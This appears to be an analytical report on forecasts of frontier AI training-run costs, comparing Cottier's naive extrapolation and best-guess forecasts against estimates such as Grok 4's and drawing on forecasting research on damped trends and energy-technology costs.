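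Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers had been increasing the computation used for post-training so quickly, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would soon match the rest of training. After that, better models would again need more computation overall. This is a good reason to expect the cost of final runs to recover from a dip, but it may not return to the old trend line, because another improvement in methods could again let developers get better models from smaller runs.

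Cottier's forecasts are about the most expensive training run, whoever carries it out, so the cheaper run for GPT-5 also has limited bearing on them. The most expensive model is often not the best one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's computation, while the computation used in the largest runs grew fivefold each year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much computation as GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. A company that gets little for its money has less reason to try a larger run.

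Changing the final run's share of the research budget can speed up or slow the growth of training costs only for a limited time. If a developer raised that share from a tenth to a half, its final runs would cost five times as much on the same budget, an increase of 0.7 OOM. Costs would grow by that much in about a year and a half at the historical rate, or three and a half years at the best-guess rate (own arithmetic). Once the share stops changing, the cost can again grow only as fast as the research budget.

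Data on the share of research computing used for final training runs are scarce. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier could use a larger share for final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the pattern is real, the leaders, whose runs are most likely to set cost records, will keep using most of their research computing for work other than final runs.

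Serving customers also takes chips. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic used about $4.1 billion of computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion for serving customers. Demand for AI services has since grown faster than the supply of chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. While chips are scarce, a developer that starts a bigger training run has to turn away some paying customers or rent more chips at a higher price.

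Developers can also choose to stop training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August 2026 because of safety concerns. It paused training of its most capable models again in September. Pauses of weeks or months would delay the costs projected in either forecast by only about that long, unless they became frequent or permanent.

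### What would speed growth up

Revenue is the most likely source of faster growth, because developers can spend it on computing and use it to show lenders that they can keep up their payments. Cottier expected costs to rise faster for a few years once AI had a clear effect on the economy, and something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion at the end of March 2026 and more than $47 billion by May. Its spending on computing rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026.

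Few people expected revenue to grow this fast. In February 2026 Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth seemed to be slowing, from 10-fold a year to 7-fold, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly expected slower growth in 2026. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter. You calls that pace almost certainly unsustainable, since it would amount to roughly 80-fold growth in a year.

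The hyperscalers' cloud revenue is growing too, but mostly more slowly than their capex. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud sales rose by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, according to 王. Cloud sales don't have to match capex each year, because a data centre earns money for many years after its owner pays for it. But if they stay far behind, investors will have less reason to fund the difference.

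Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue each forecast requires. In 2025, Anthropic spent nearly as much on research computing as it received in revenue. If a developer kept to that ratio and spent a tenth of its research computing budget on one final training run, it would need revenue of about $2.3 trillion a year to pay for a $233 billion run. Starting from $47 billion in May 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 90% a year to reach that level in 2032, or by about 33% a year to reach it in 2040 (own arithmetic). A developer could manage with less revenue if it gave the final run a larger share of the budget or kept borrowing. It would need more if it spent a smaller share of its revenue on research, as large, established companies usually do.

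## Which forecast has been closer so far?

As of late 2026, the most expensive training run with a public cost estimate is Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's language model, released on 9 July 2025, cost $490 million to train. For the middle of 2025, the naive extrapolation gives $97 million and the best-guess forecast gives $480 million (own arithmetic). Cottier's best guess was almost exactly right about the level of costs two and a half years after he published it, while the naive extrapolation was too low by a factor of five. The evidence on growth so far favours the naive rate, but nearly all of it comes from before 2025, a period for which the best guess assumed the same rate.

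### The estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI started with what was known about the training of Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training for the next one. It estimated that training the new model took 246 million H100-hours, or about 100 days on 100,000 H100 chips (own arithmetic). It then converted the hours into dollars in two ways.

The first method multiplies the hours by the rental price of an H100, which has a 90% interval of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. This gives a median cost of $490 million.

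The second estimate treats xAI as the owner of the chips and, as in the 2024 cost study, adds the hardware's loss of value during the run to the electricity bill. The median cost is again $490 million. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI roughly doubled that for switches and other equipment, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and took three-quarters of the result because chips rarely draw their maximum. On these assumptions, the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which at typical prices cost around $40 million, or 8% of the total (own arithmetic).

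The match between the two methods shows that the price per hour is reasonable whether xAI rented or owned its chips. It doesn't show that the number of hours is right, because both methods assume 246 million hours. Epoch AI warns that this number depends largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague".

Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost would have to be more than 2.3 times the true cost to change which forecast was closer, since the halfway point between the two forecasts for mid-2025 is about $216 million on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). Inflation makes much less difference. US prices rose by a little under a fifth between 2021 and 2025, which would lower the estimate for Grok 4 to roughly $410 million in 2021 dollars.

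OpenAI's spending allows a rougher check of the forecasts for the start of 2025, which are $55 million from the naive extrapolation and $380 million from the best guess. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took more than about 30% of that sum, its cost was closer to the best guess (own arithmetic). That share seems likely because GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model of the period, but nobody outside the company knows the split.

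### Was the starting cost too low, or did spending jump?

Grok 4 is one data point. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, estimated the costs of earlier large models too, and Epoch AI's current version of their table runs to Grok 4. It gives every cost in 2023 dollars and rounds most of them to one digit. Four models in the table set a new record for cost between late 2022 and 2025. The last two columns below are this report's own arithmetic, with the best guess extended back from 2025 at the historical growth rate:

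| Model | Release | Estimated cost | Naive extrapolation | Best-guess path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | $5 million | $5 million | $36 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | $7 million | $50 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | $50 million | $33 million | $230 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | $97 million | $480 million |

The naive forecast was closer in the summer of 2024, but the best guess was closer a year later. Record costs rise in jumps, so which forecast is closer depends heavily on whether a jump has just happened.

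The known record can also be too low but not too high, because it leaves out any run whose cost nobody could estimate. A known run that cost far more than a forecast is therefore good evidence that the forecast was too low, while a known record below a forecast is weaker evidence that the forecast was too high. GPT-4 and Grok 4 both cost more than five times the naive figure, but the gap between Llama 3.1 and the best guess may only mean that the table is missing the most expensive run of mid-2024.

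Cottier's corrections imply that Minerva's estimated cost should be four times as high. With that change and the same growth rate, the naive extrapolation starts from $13 million in mid-2022 and reaches about $390 million three years later. Grok 4 is then only 1.3 times as expensive as forecast, which removes about 85% of the extrapolation's original error on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic).

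But later estimates only partly support the idea that Cottier's old costs were four times too low. His Method 1 estimate for GPT-3 was $700,000. Four times that is $2.8 million, and Epoch AI's table has $2 million. Four times his estimate for PaLM is $13 million, but the table has $3 million, almost the same as his original figure. The table values the Nvidia chips used for GPT-3 at market prices, but Google's TPUs at what they probably cost Google to make. Minerva, like PaLM, ran on TPUs, so by the later method its original estimate was probably about right.

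GPT-3.5 supports the same conclusion. The naive extrapolation matched the record in November 2022, but fell far behind less than four months later, when GPT-4 cost eight times as much as GPT-3.5. On these figures, the extrapolation's error came mainly from a sudden rise in spending just after Cottier's data ended. His higher starting cost fit the new level, but partly for a different reason than the one he gave.

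### How fast have costs grown?

Epoch AI currently puts growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. That is close to the 0.49 orders of magnitude a year in the naive extrapolation and far above the 0.2 in the best guess. Epoch AI doesn't specify on its trends page which models or years its figure covers, so it is worth checking against other numbers.

Epoch AI reports on the same page that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that costs grow 3.4 times a year, or 0.53 OOM. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in computing is 4 to 6 times a year, which implies that costs grow 2.7 to 4.0 times a year, or 0.43 to 0.60 OOM (own arithmetic). The two growth rates cover different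 periods, and chip performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. Still, a rate of 3.5 times a year is consistent with the growth of frontier language models since 2020.

It conflicts with the figure beside Epoch AI's cost table, which puts growth in spending on large models at 2.4 times a year. That rate matches the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, which goes back to 2016 and includes models trained on TPUs. Without those models, the study's rate is 0.47 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or about 3 times. The title of Epoch's page gives a doubling time of eight months, which implies 2.8 times a year. All these rates are above the best guess's upper limit of 0.3 OOM a year, or about 2 times.

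Three models in the table can be compared more directly, since their developers all used Nvidia chips and Epoch AI calculated their costs in a similar way. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the cost rose from $2 million to $40 million, or by 0.46 OOM a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, it rose by 0.47 OOM a year (own arithmetic). Both rates are almost exactly the naive rate, although the naive extrapolation started too low to predict the cost of GPT-4 or Grok 4.

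Mixing different kinds of cost can easily distort such comparisons. Meyer reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost "more than" $100 million. Altman didn't say what that included. Using $100 million for GPT-4 and Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4 lowers the growth rate between them to 0.30 OOM a year (own arithmetic), the top of the best guess's range. Altman's figure may include experiments and staff, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out, so the lower rate probably results from mixing the two kinds of cost.

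None of these rates tests the slowdown that Cottier expected from 2025. His slow rate had applied for only half a year when xAI released Grok 4. In that time, growing at 0.2 rather than 0.49 OOM a year changes the cost by a factor of 1.4 (own arithmetic), which is less than the plausible error in the Grok 4 estimate.

The results do count against one of Cottier's reasons for expecting slower growth. In 2023, he thought the evidence was "strong enough to conclude" that the cost of the most expensive run was growing much more slowly than costs in general. He based this on his trend of 0.2 OOM a year for large-scale systems. If the record had grown at that rate from Minerva's cost, it would have been $13 million in mid-2025, but Grok 4 cost nearly 40 times that (own arithmetic). The same trend gave $80 million for a typical large-scale system at the start of 2030, with a 90% interval from $6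 million to $700 million. Grok 4's cost was already well into the upper part of that interval four and a half years earlier.

Without that trend, Cottier's best-guess growth rate would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.2. His other reason was that developers would find it hard to pay for runs above $1 billion, and no run with a public cost estimate has reached that level.

### No new record since July 2025

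In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database month by month. Its chart, with data to July 2026, shows the record at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, about the level Grok 4 set. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the leading closed models of 2026.

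If no developer has in fact spent more than xAI did on Grok 4, the naive extrapolation is about to become the more accurate forecast. It reaches $490 million in December 2026, when the best guess stands at $930 million. If costs have instead kept growing at 3.5 times a year, both forecasts are now too low (own arithmetic):

| Growth since Grok 4 | Most expensive run in December 2026 | Naive extrapolation ($490 million) | Best guess ($930 million) |
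|---|---|---|---|
| None | $490 million | About right | 1.9 times too high |
| 0.2 OOM a year | $940 million | 1.9 times too low | About right |
| 0.54 OOM a year | $2.9 billion | 5.9 times too low | 3.1 times too low |

In the first row, the naive extrapolation would have the right cost despite having the wrong growth rate. In the last row, the best guess would be closer in dollars, even though its growth rate was too low by more than half.

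A pause of 16 or 17 months isn't unusual. In Epoch AI's table, the record training cost was $4 million in December 2019, when OpenAI published OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Almost three years later, GPT-3.5 raised the record to only $5 million. The record also rose by just a quarter in the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, before Grok 4 multiplied it by ten within a year. The table may have missed expensive runs in both periods, but a forecaster who took either pause for the end of growth would have been wrong.

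Company filings now give exact figures for total spending on computing, but not for individual training runs. Anthropic published its accounts in 2026 before selling shares to the public. It spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. An amended filing of 10 November brought the total for the first nine months of 2026 to about $18.8 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

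These sums cover both training and serving customers, so estimating the cost of final runs means borrowing percentages from other years and companies. Suppose that Anthropic used 60% of its computing for research, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply, and gave a tenth of that to final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. Its final runs in those nine months would then have cost about $1.1 billion in total. For mid-2026, the naive extrapolation gives $300 million for the single most expensive run and the best guess gives $760 million (own arithmetic). Either would fit within $1.1 billion, so we can't yet tell from the filings which forecast is closer.

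Growth in AI companies' budgets hasn't slowed. Anthropic's contracts commit it to pay $70.7 billion, nearly all of it for computing, in the year to September 2027. That is about three times what it spent the year before, or slightly more (own arithmetic). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its 2026 budget is also triple that of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If budgets triple every year while the cost of the largest training run grows by only 1.6 times, as in the best guess, that run's share of the budget falls by almost half each year. This could happen for a while, as GPT-5's smaller training run showed, but it wouldn't be a sign that money was short.

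Developers also have the hardware for much larger training runs. By this report's calculation, xAI's Colossus 2 could do all the computing needed to train Grok 4 in about a week.

Secrecy is the simpler explanation for at least part of the flat record in training costs. Epoch AI could estimate Grok 4's cost only because xAI had described its training in some detail, and outsiders have little information about models whose developers disclose less. But rising budgets don't prove that anyone has trained a more expensive model, since developers can use the extra computing to run experiments and serve customers. An estimate for one leading 2026 model, made the same way as Grok 4's, would be far better evidence about the slowdown than anything now available.

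### How other forecasts did

Several people had forecast the cost of the largest run before or shortly after Cottier did, and their forecasts for about 2025 differ by a factor of 20,000. The table compares them with Grok 4. The figures for mid-2025 and the comparisons are own arithmetic:

| Forecast | Most expensive run | Compared with Grok 4's $490 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser's projection, 2022 | About $700 billion in mid-2025 | 1,400 times as much |
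| Dario Amodei, 2023 | $10 billion in 2025 | 20 times |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | Twice |
| Cottier's best guess, 2023 | $480 million in mid-2025 | About the same |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $305 million in mid-2025 | Three-fifths |
| Cottier's naive extrapolation, 2023 | $97 million in mid-2025 | A fifth |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | A fourteenth |

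Lohn and Musser projected that one training run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2027. They didn't expect this to happen and made the projection to show that the trend had to break. It did break, or had never been that fast. But their argument only ruled out continued growth of about one order of magnitude a year. Costs have since grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, which their argument allowed. At that rate, a run would cost as much as US GDP in the mid-2030s. Heim gave the same period in a 2023 warning that Meyer cites.

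Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast costs that were much too high if he meant amortised cost, even though his company is one of the few that know what frontier training costs. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In 2024, as Cottier and colleagues note, he still expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's released models in 2024 is half that. He may instead have meant the cost of buying the hardware. His forecast for 2025 would then be right, because at GPT-4's ratio of purchase cost to amortised cost, the hardware for Grok 4 would have cost about $10 billion to buy (own arithmetic).

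Cotra's forecast, made five years ahead, was within a factor of two because it assumed that spending would keep growing at close to its existing rate until 2025. She expected growth to slow after that, but nobody has good data for those years yet.

The $35 million forecast by superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament looks better against the known record at the end of 2024, the date they were asked about, which was $50 million for Llama 3.1. But GPT-4 had already passed $35 million in March 2023, and their later forecasts were much further off. These forecasts assumed the sharpest slowdown of any in the table and imply that no run would cost as much as Grok 4 until about 2057 (own arithmetic). xAI reached that cost within seven months of the end of 2024.

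## When has continuing a trend beaten assuming that it slows?

The record of AI training costs since 2022 is too short to show whether forecasters should generally continue a trend or expect it to slow. Researchers have compared the two approaches on much larger datasets, and the results differ by field. For business and economic data, forecasts that assumed the trend would gradually fade were more accurate on average. For the costs of energy technologies such as solar panels, forecasts that continued the trend were mostly more accurate than those of experts, who expected less progress.

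### Damped trends

A simple forecasting method estimates the current level of a quantity and its recent trend, then adds the same amount for every future period. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, shrank the trend a little each period instead. The forecast for *m* periods ahead is:

forecast = latest level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*) × latest trend

The damping factor φ (phi) is usually between 0 and 1. At 1 the trend continues unchanged, and at 0 the forecast stays flat. In between, each period adds only a fraction φ of what the previous one added, so the forecast levels off at a ceiling equal to the latest level plus φ/(1 − φ) times the latest trend. For each series, a computer chooses the φ that would have given the smallest errors in past forecasts one period ahead.

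They tested the method on 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had assembled for the first of the M-competitions between forecasting methods. For each series, they withheld the last 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months and compared the forecasts with what had happened. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with a straight trend. The gap grew from 0.4 percentage points one period ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) to 3.1 points 18 periods ahead (21.7% against 24.8%).

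Damping helps because part of any estimated trend is chance, and a straight-line forecast repeats that error in every future period. Straight-line forecasts typically overshot the data at long horizons. But damping improved accuracy little where the trend was strong. In a smaller sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The computer damped only about a fifth of them, and the forecasts were about as accurate as without damping. Quarterly and monthly trends were more erratic. The computer damped more than 70% of those series, which improved the forecasts. Another system that damped every series made some extremely large errors, and its forecasts were well below the data when the trend was strong.

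McKenzie and Gardner (2010), who invented the damped-trend method, report that it has performed well in numerous studies since. Others have relied on it too. In the M4 competition, which used 100,000 time series, the benchmark was the average of three simple forecasts, one with no trend, one with a straight trend and one with a damped trend. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this benchmark, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020).

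Continuing a straight-line trend can still give the more accurate forecast when the data suit it. In *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998) examined telecommunications series that were more alike than the M-competition series. Robust Trend, which continues a straight-line trend, had done well on them.

### Damping the naive extrapolation

The same formula can be applied to the logarithm of training cost. The latest level is 6.51, for Minerva in mid-2022, and the latest trend is 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The results depend heavily on φ (own arithmetic):

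| Share of growth kept each year (φ) | Cost in mid-2025 | Year in which cost passes $233 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (naive extrapolation) | $97 million | 2032 |
| 98% | $84 million | 2034 |
| 95% | $70 million | 2037 |
| 92% | $58 million | 2046 |
| 90% | $51 million | Never (levels off near $84 billion) |

If growth keeps less than about 91% of its size each year, the cost never reaches the threshold. This limit assumes that damping starts in the first year, as it does in the formula. If the first year's growth stays at 0.49 and damping starts a year later, the cost just passes the threshold around 2066 even when growth keeps only 90% of its size each year (own arithmetic).

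Past data hardly narrow down φ. Cottier estimated growth of 0.55 OOM a year before September 2015 and 0.44 after. The midpoints of those periods are nearly seven years apart, so growth kept about 97% of its size each year (φ ≈ 0.97), which would mean reaching the threshold in 2035. But both estimates have wide 90% intervals, and combining their opposite ends gives a φ as low as 0.86 or as high as 1.09, where any value above 1 means growth was speeding up (own arithmetic). Cottier's estimate for the period from October 2017 is 0.58, which suggests no slowdown.

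More recent costs don't help much in estimating φ either, because by mid-2025 the highest and lowest paths in the table differ by less than a factor of two, while Grok 4 raised the highest known cost tenfold within a year. Estimating φ from actual costs would take many years, and by then the forecast would be of little use.

A value of about 0.935 puts the threshold date at 2040, the same as Cottier's best guess, although this path starts from Minerva's much lower cost. Its growth rate falls gradually, reaching 0.2 OOM a year in about 2036 (own arithmetic), whereas Cottier cut growth to that rate in 2025. The two paths imply very different costs before 2040.

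Gardner and McKenzie's results apply only loosely to these paths. Their yearly forecasts extended at most six years ahead, while the naive extrapolation covers ten. They also damped trends in the original figures rather than in logarithms. In dollars, each yearly increase in the naive extrapolation is 3.1 times the previous one, equivalent to a φ of 3.1 (own arithmetic). Gardner and McKenzie called any φ above 1 "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic system and didn't allow it in their tests. They therefore compared damping with linear growth, not exponential growth.

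### Technology costs

Technology costs do change exponentially, so they are a closer match on that point. Farmer and Lafond model them as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock.

They tested it by picking a past date, estimating the drift from the previous six years of data and forecasting the cost up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from every possible date for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the real costs. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the model predicted. With only six years of data behind each forecast, the typical error ten years ahead should be roughly five times the error one year ahead (own arithmetic, from the simplest version of the model). Shocks tended to persist from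 one year to the next, and the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would have produced.

The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend, although few series were long enough to test such forecasts. Damping would therefore have had little bias to correct over the ten years that the naive extrapolation covers. The forecasts also became more accurate as they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest period tested in detail. This is expected if the underlying trends are steady.

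Damping a trend that lasts can lead to large errors, as it would have for solar panels. Between 1980 and 2013, the price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year, or by a factor of about 27 in total. A forecaster in 1980 who knew that rate but expected each year's fall to be 95% as large as the last (φ = 0.95) would have predicted a 2013 price nearly six times the actual one (own arithmetic). Using the same φ for training costs delays the date they are forecast to reach the threshold by less than five years.

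However, Farmer and Lafond's sample favours continuing the trend. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period. The 13 included petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting partway through the period wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

Their results also suggest how much wider the naive extrapolation's range of 2031 to 2036 should be. Technologies with faster trends had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. If training costs followed it, a typical one-year shock would multiply or divide the cost by 1.7 on one curve and 2.4 on the other. With these shocks and 13 years of past data, their formula gives 90% ranges of about 2029 to 2039 and 2028 to 2047 (own arithmetic). These ranges are rough because training costs have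 grown faster than the cost of any of the 53 technologies fell.

Wide ranges are normal for trend forecasts of this kind. Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to keep getting cheaper by about 10% a year, but still gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* extended the cost trend for solar electricity from data up to 2009 and gave a best forecast of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

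Adding information about what drives a trend may not improve forecasts much. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also predicted costs from the total number of units produced so far, on the theory that makers learn from experience. These forecasts were only slightly better than those made by extending the trend over time, and when one method made a large error, the other usually did too.

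### Experts and energy models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of possible costs. The model forecasts, made as of various past years, came from four statistical models that continued past trends, based either on time or on how much of the technology had been installed. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*).

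The models' central forecasts were closer to the real cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, and their 90% ranges contained the real cost much more often. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that both methods' central forecasts were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues attribute the faster-than-trend fall in costs to government policies and to social and market changes across the energy sector.

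Because the six technologies are related and the forecasts cover the same period, the results are closer to one test than to six. If government support pushed down the cost of several technologies at once, any method that predicted lower costs would have looked more accurate. The forecasts also covered ten years at most, and the researchers cautioned against concluding that models beat experts in general.

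Other energy forecasts, such as those for onshore wind costs, have erred in the same direction. In the five years before Berkeley Lab published *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, onshore wind's learning rate (the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles) was 35% to 46%. That was two to four times the long-term rate, and most of the experts the lab had surveyed in 2015 did not expect it.

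This mistake has recurred in the models that governments use to plan energy policy. Way and colleagues (2022) tested trend forecasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. They argue that traditional energy models have systematically overestimated the costs of renewable technologies and underestimated how fast they would be installed. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as overly pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

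Experts may hold back because a steep forecast sounds foolish. Gambhir, an energy researcher, said in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar prices have already fallen that fast. Cottier may have cut the growth rate out of similar caution. He rejected 0.39 orders of magnitude a year because $200 billion for a single training run by 2035 seemed too much. A forecaster in 1980 might have found a 27-fold fall in solar prices equally hard to believe.

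But experts sometimes expect too much improvement. US nuclear power became more expensive over several decades, and Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of its cost were consistently too low by roughly a factor of three. Forecasters had expected it to do better than its own record. More generally, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews in which experts were often seriously overconfident, whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

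### From solar panels to training budgets

A technology can get cheaper without anyone having to find more money. When the price of solar modules falls, more people can afford them, manufacturers gain experience, and the price falls further. Training costs, however, rise only if some company decides to pay more than anyone has paid before. If the trend continues, that company must find 3.1 times as much money each year, from its income or from investors who expect to be repaid. This growth can also sustain itself, because better models bring in revenue, but only if revenue grows fast enough to support the higher spending.

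Training cost corresponds to total spending on solar panels. The number of panels installed corresponds to the amount of computing in a training run. Buyers can install more panels each year without spending proportionally more, and computing likewise grows faster than training cost. A forecast of either the price or the number of panels could therefore be right while a forecast of total spending was wrong.

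The size of the increase alone is not a reason to expect a slowdown. The cost of a transistor fell by about eight OOM over 37 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, much further than the 4.86 OOM between Minerva and the threshold. But a price can keep dividing by ten without reaching zero, whereas if Minerva's cost rose by eight OOM, one training run would cost about $330 trillion, nearly three times the world's output in 2025. The pace is also unusual. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, fell by 0.36 OOM a year, compared with growth of 0.49 for training costs (own arithmetic).

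In that respect, training budgets are more like the company sales in the M-competitions, which depend on how much customers can pay. Damping improved those forecasts on average, but many of the sales trends were weak or erratic, while the trend in training costs is strong. The energy studies cover strong exponential trends, but nobody's income directly limits the quantities they measure. A forecaster who relies on only one of these fields will be too confident.

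### Horizon, length of record and distance from a limit

The choice of approach matters little for a forecast of two or three years. Assuming that each year's growth rate is 95% of the previous year's, rather than constant, lowers a three-year forecast by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the likely error in the starting cost. It lowers a ten-year forecast by a factor of about 15 (own arithmetic). Continuing the trend is therefore a sensible default for the near future, but the case for assuming that growth slows is stronger for longer forecasts.

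Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found it hard to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, few stated how confident the forecaster was, and most had no simple method, such as continuing the trend, to compare them with.

Continuing the trend works better when the record is long and steady, because more years of data make the estimated growth rate more reliable and leave less chance variation for damping to remove. Cottier's data cover 13 years, slightly less than the median of 15 for the technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested. With 124 data points, they are a better guide to the cost of the average notable system than to that of the most expensive run. The highest cost can stay almost flat for years and then multiply, and damping is better suited to such an erratic record.

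Whether continuing a trend beats assuming that it slows may depend most on how close the trend is to a limit. *Technological forecasting*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can distinguish an exponential curve from the early part of a logistic curve, which rises in the same way and then levels off at a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the annual growth rate is the original rate multiplied by (1 − cost ÷ ceiling). When the cost is a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of the original rate, so past data give almost no warning of the slowdown.

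A ceiling on spending therefore delays the naive date much less than a damped trend does, unless the ceiling is close to or below $233 billion. If growth starts at 0.49 OOM a year, a ceiling of $1 trillion delays the date when the cost passes $233 billion by only about three months, and a ceiling of $300 billion delays it by about 16 months. With any ceiling below $233 billion, the cost never reaches that level (own arithmetic). A damped trend that starts at the same rate, with the growth rate falling by 5% each year, reaches $233 billion more than four years after the naive date, however high the ceiling is.

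*The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolyser costs, found that equally defensible models could give very different projections from the same learning rate. For AI training costs, too, a better estimate of past growth can't show whether growth will slow gradually over time or only near a ceiling. Spending is limited by income, so slowing near a ceiling is more plausible than gradual slowing. A forecaster who accepts this should stay close to the trend until the largest training runs use a substantial share of the money developers can raise.

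Expert judgement may be more useful for locating that ceiling than for choosing a growth rate. Because experts are bad at forecasting the costs of new technologies, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends asking them how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised. Forecasters then use the past record of similar technologies to estimate how fast the cost will fall. When researchers checked this method against solar, wind and concentrating solar power, 83% to 100% of the actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges. The equivalent for AI would be to ask experts what a developer could earn and borrow, and to use their answers to estimate when training costs will reach the ceiling.

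## How should each forecast be read and used?

The 2032 and 2040 forecasts are different kinds of claim, so they don't contradict each other. The naive extrapolation gives 2032 as the year when the cost of the largest training run would pass $233 billion if it kept growing by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from Minerva's level. The best-guess forecast, 2040, is when Cottier actually expected the cost to pass that amount.

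Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla drew the same distinction in 2022, when they projected training compute for Epoch AI and wrote that "we present projections, not predictions". They calculated where 70 years of past trends would lead if they continued, but did not say whether to expect this.

### Using the conditional forecast

Suppose growth slows in 2027 and the largest run of 2032 costs $20 billion. The naive extrapolation would have been a bad prediction, but the claim about what runs would cost if growth continued would not be disproved, because growth did not continue. That claim could still be wrong about the past. Its starting cost has already proved a poor guide, and the cost of the most expensive run may not grow as fast as the average.

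The extrapolation is most useful as a baseline. Someone who forecasts lower spending should be able to name what will change and roughly when. Later, they can check whether their judgement did better than extending the trend.

Sometimes the baseline leads to something impossible, such as a training run that costs as much as US GDP. The trend must then break, but this only limits average growth up to the year in question. From Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025, the cost of a run would stay below 2021 US GDP until 2035 if growth averaged less than 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, and until 2040 if it averaged less than 0.32 (own arithmetic). The limit doesn't determine when growth slows, which could happen immediately or only after costs had followed the old trend until 2034.

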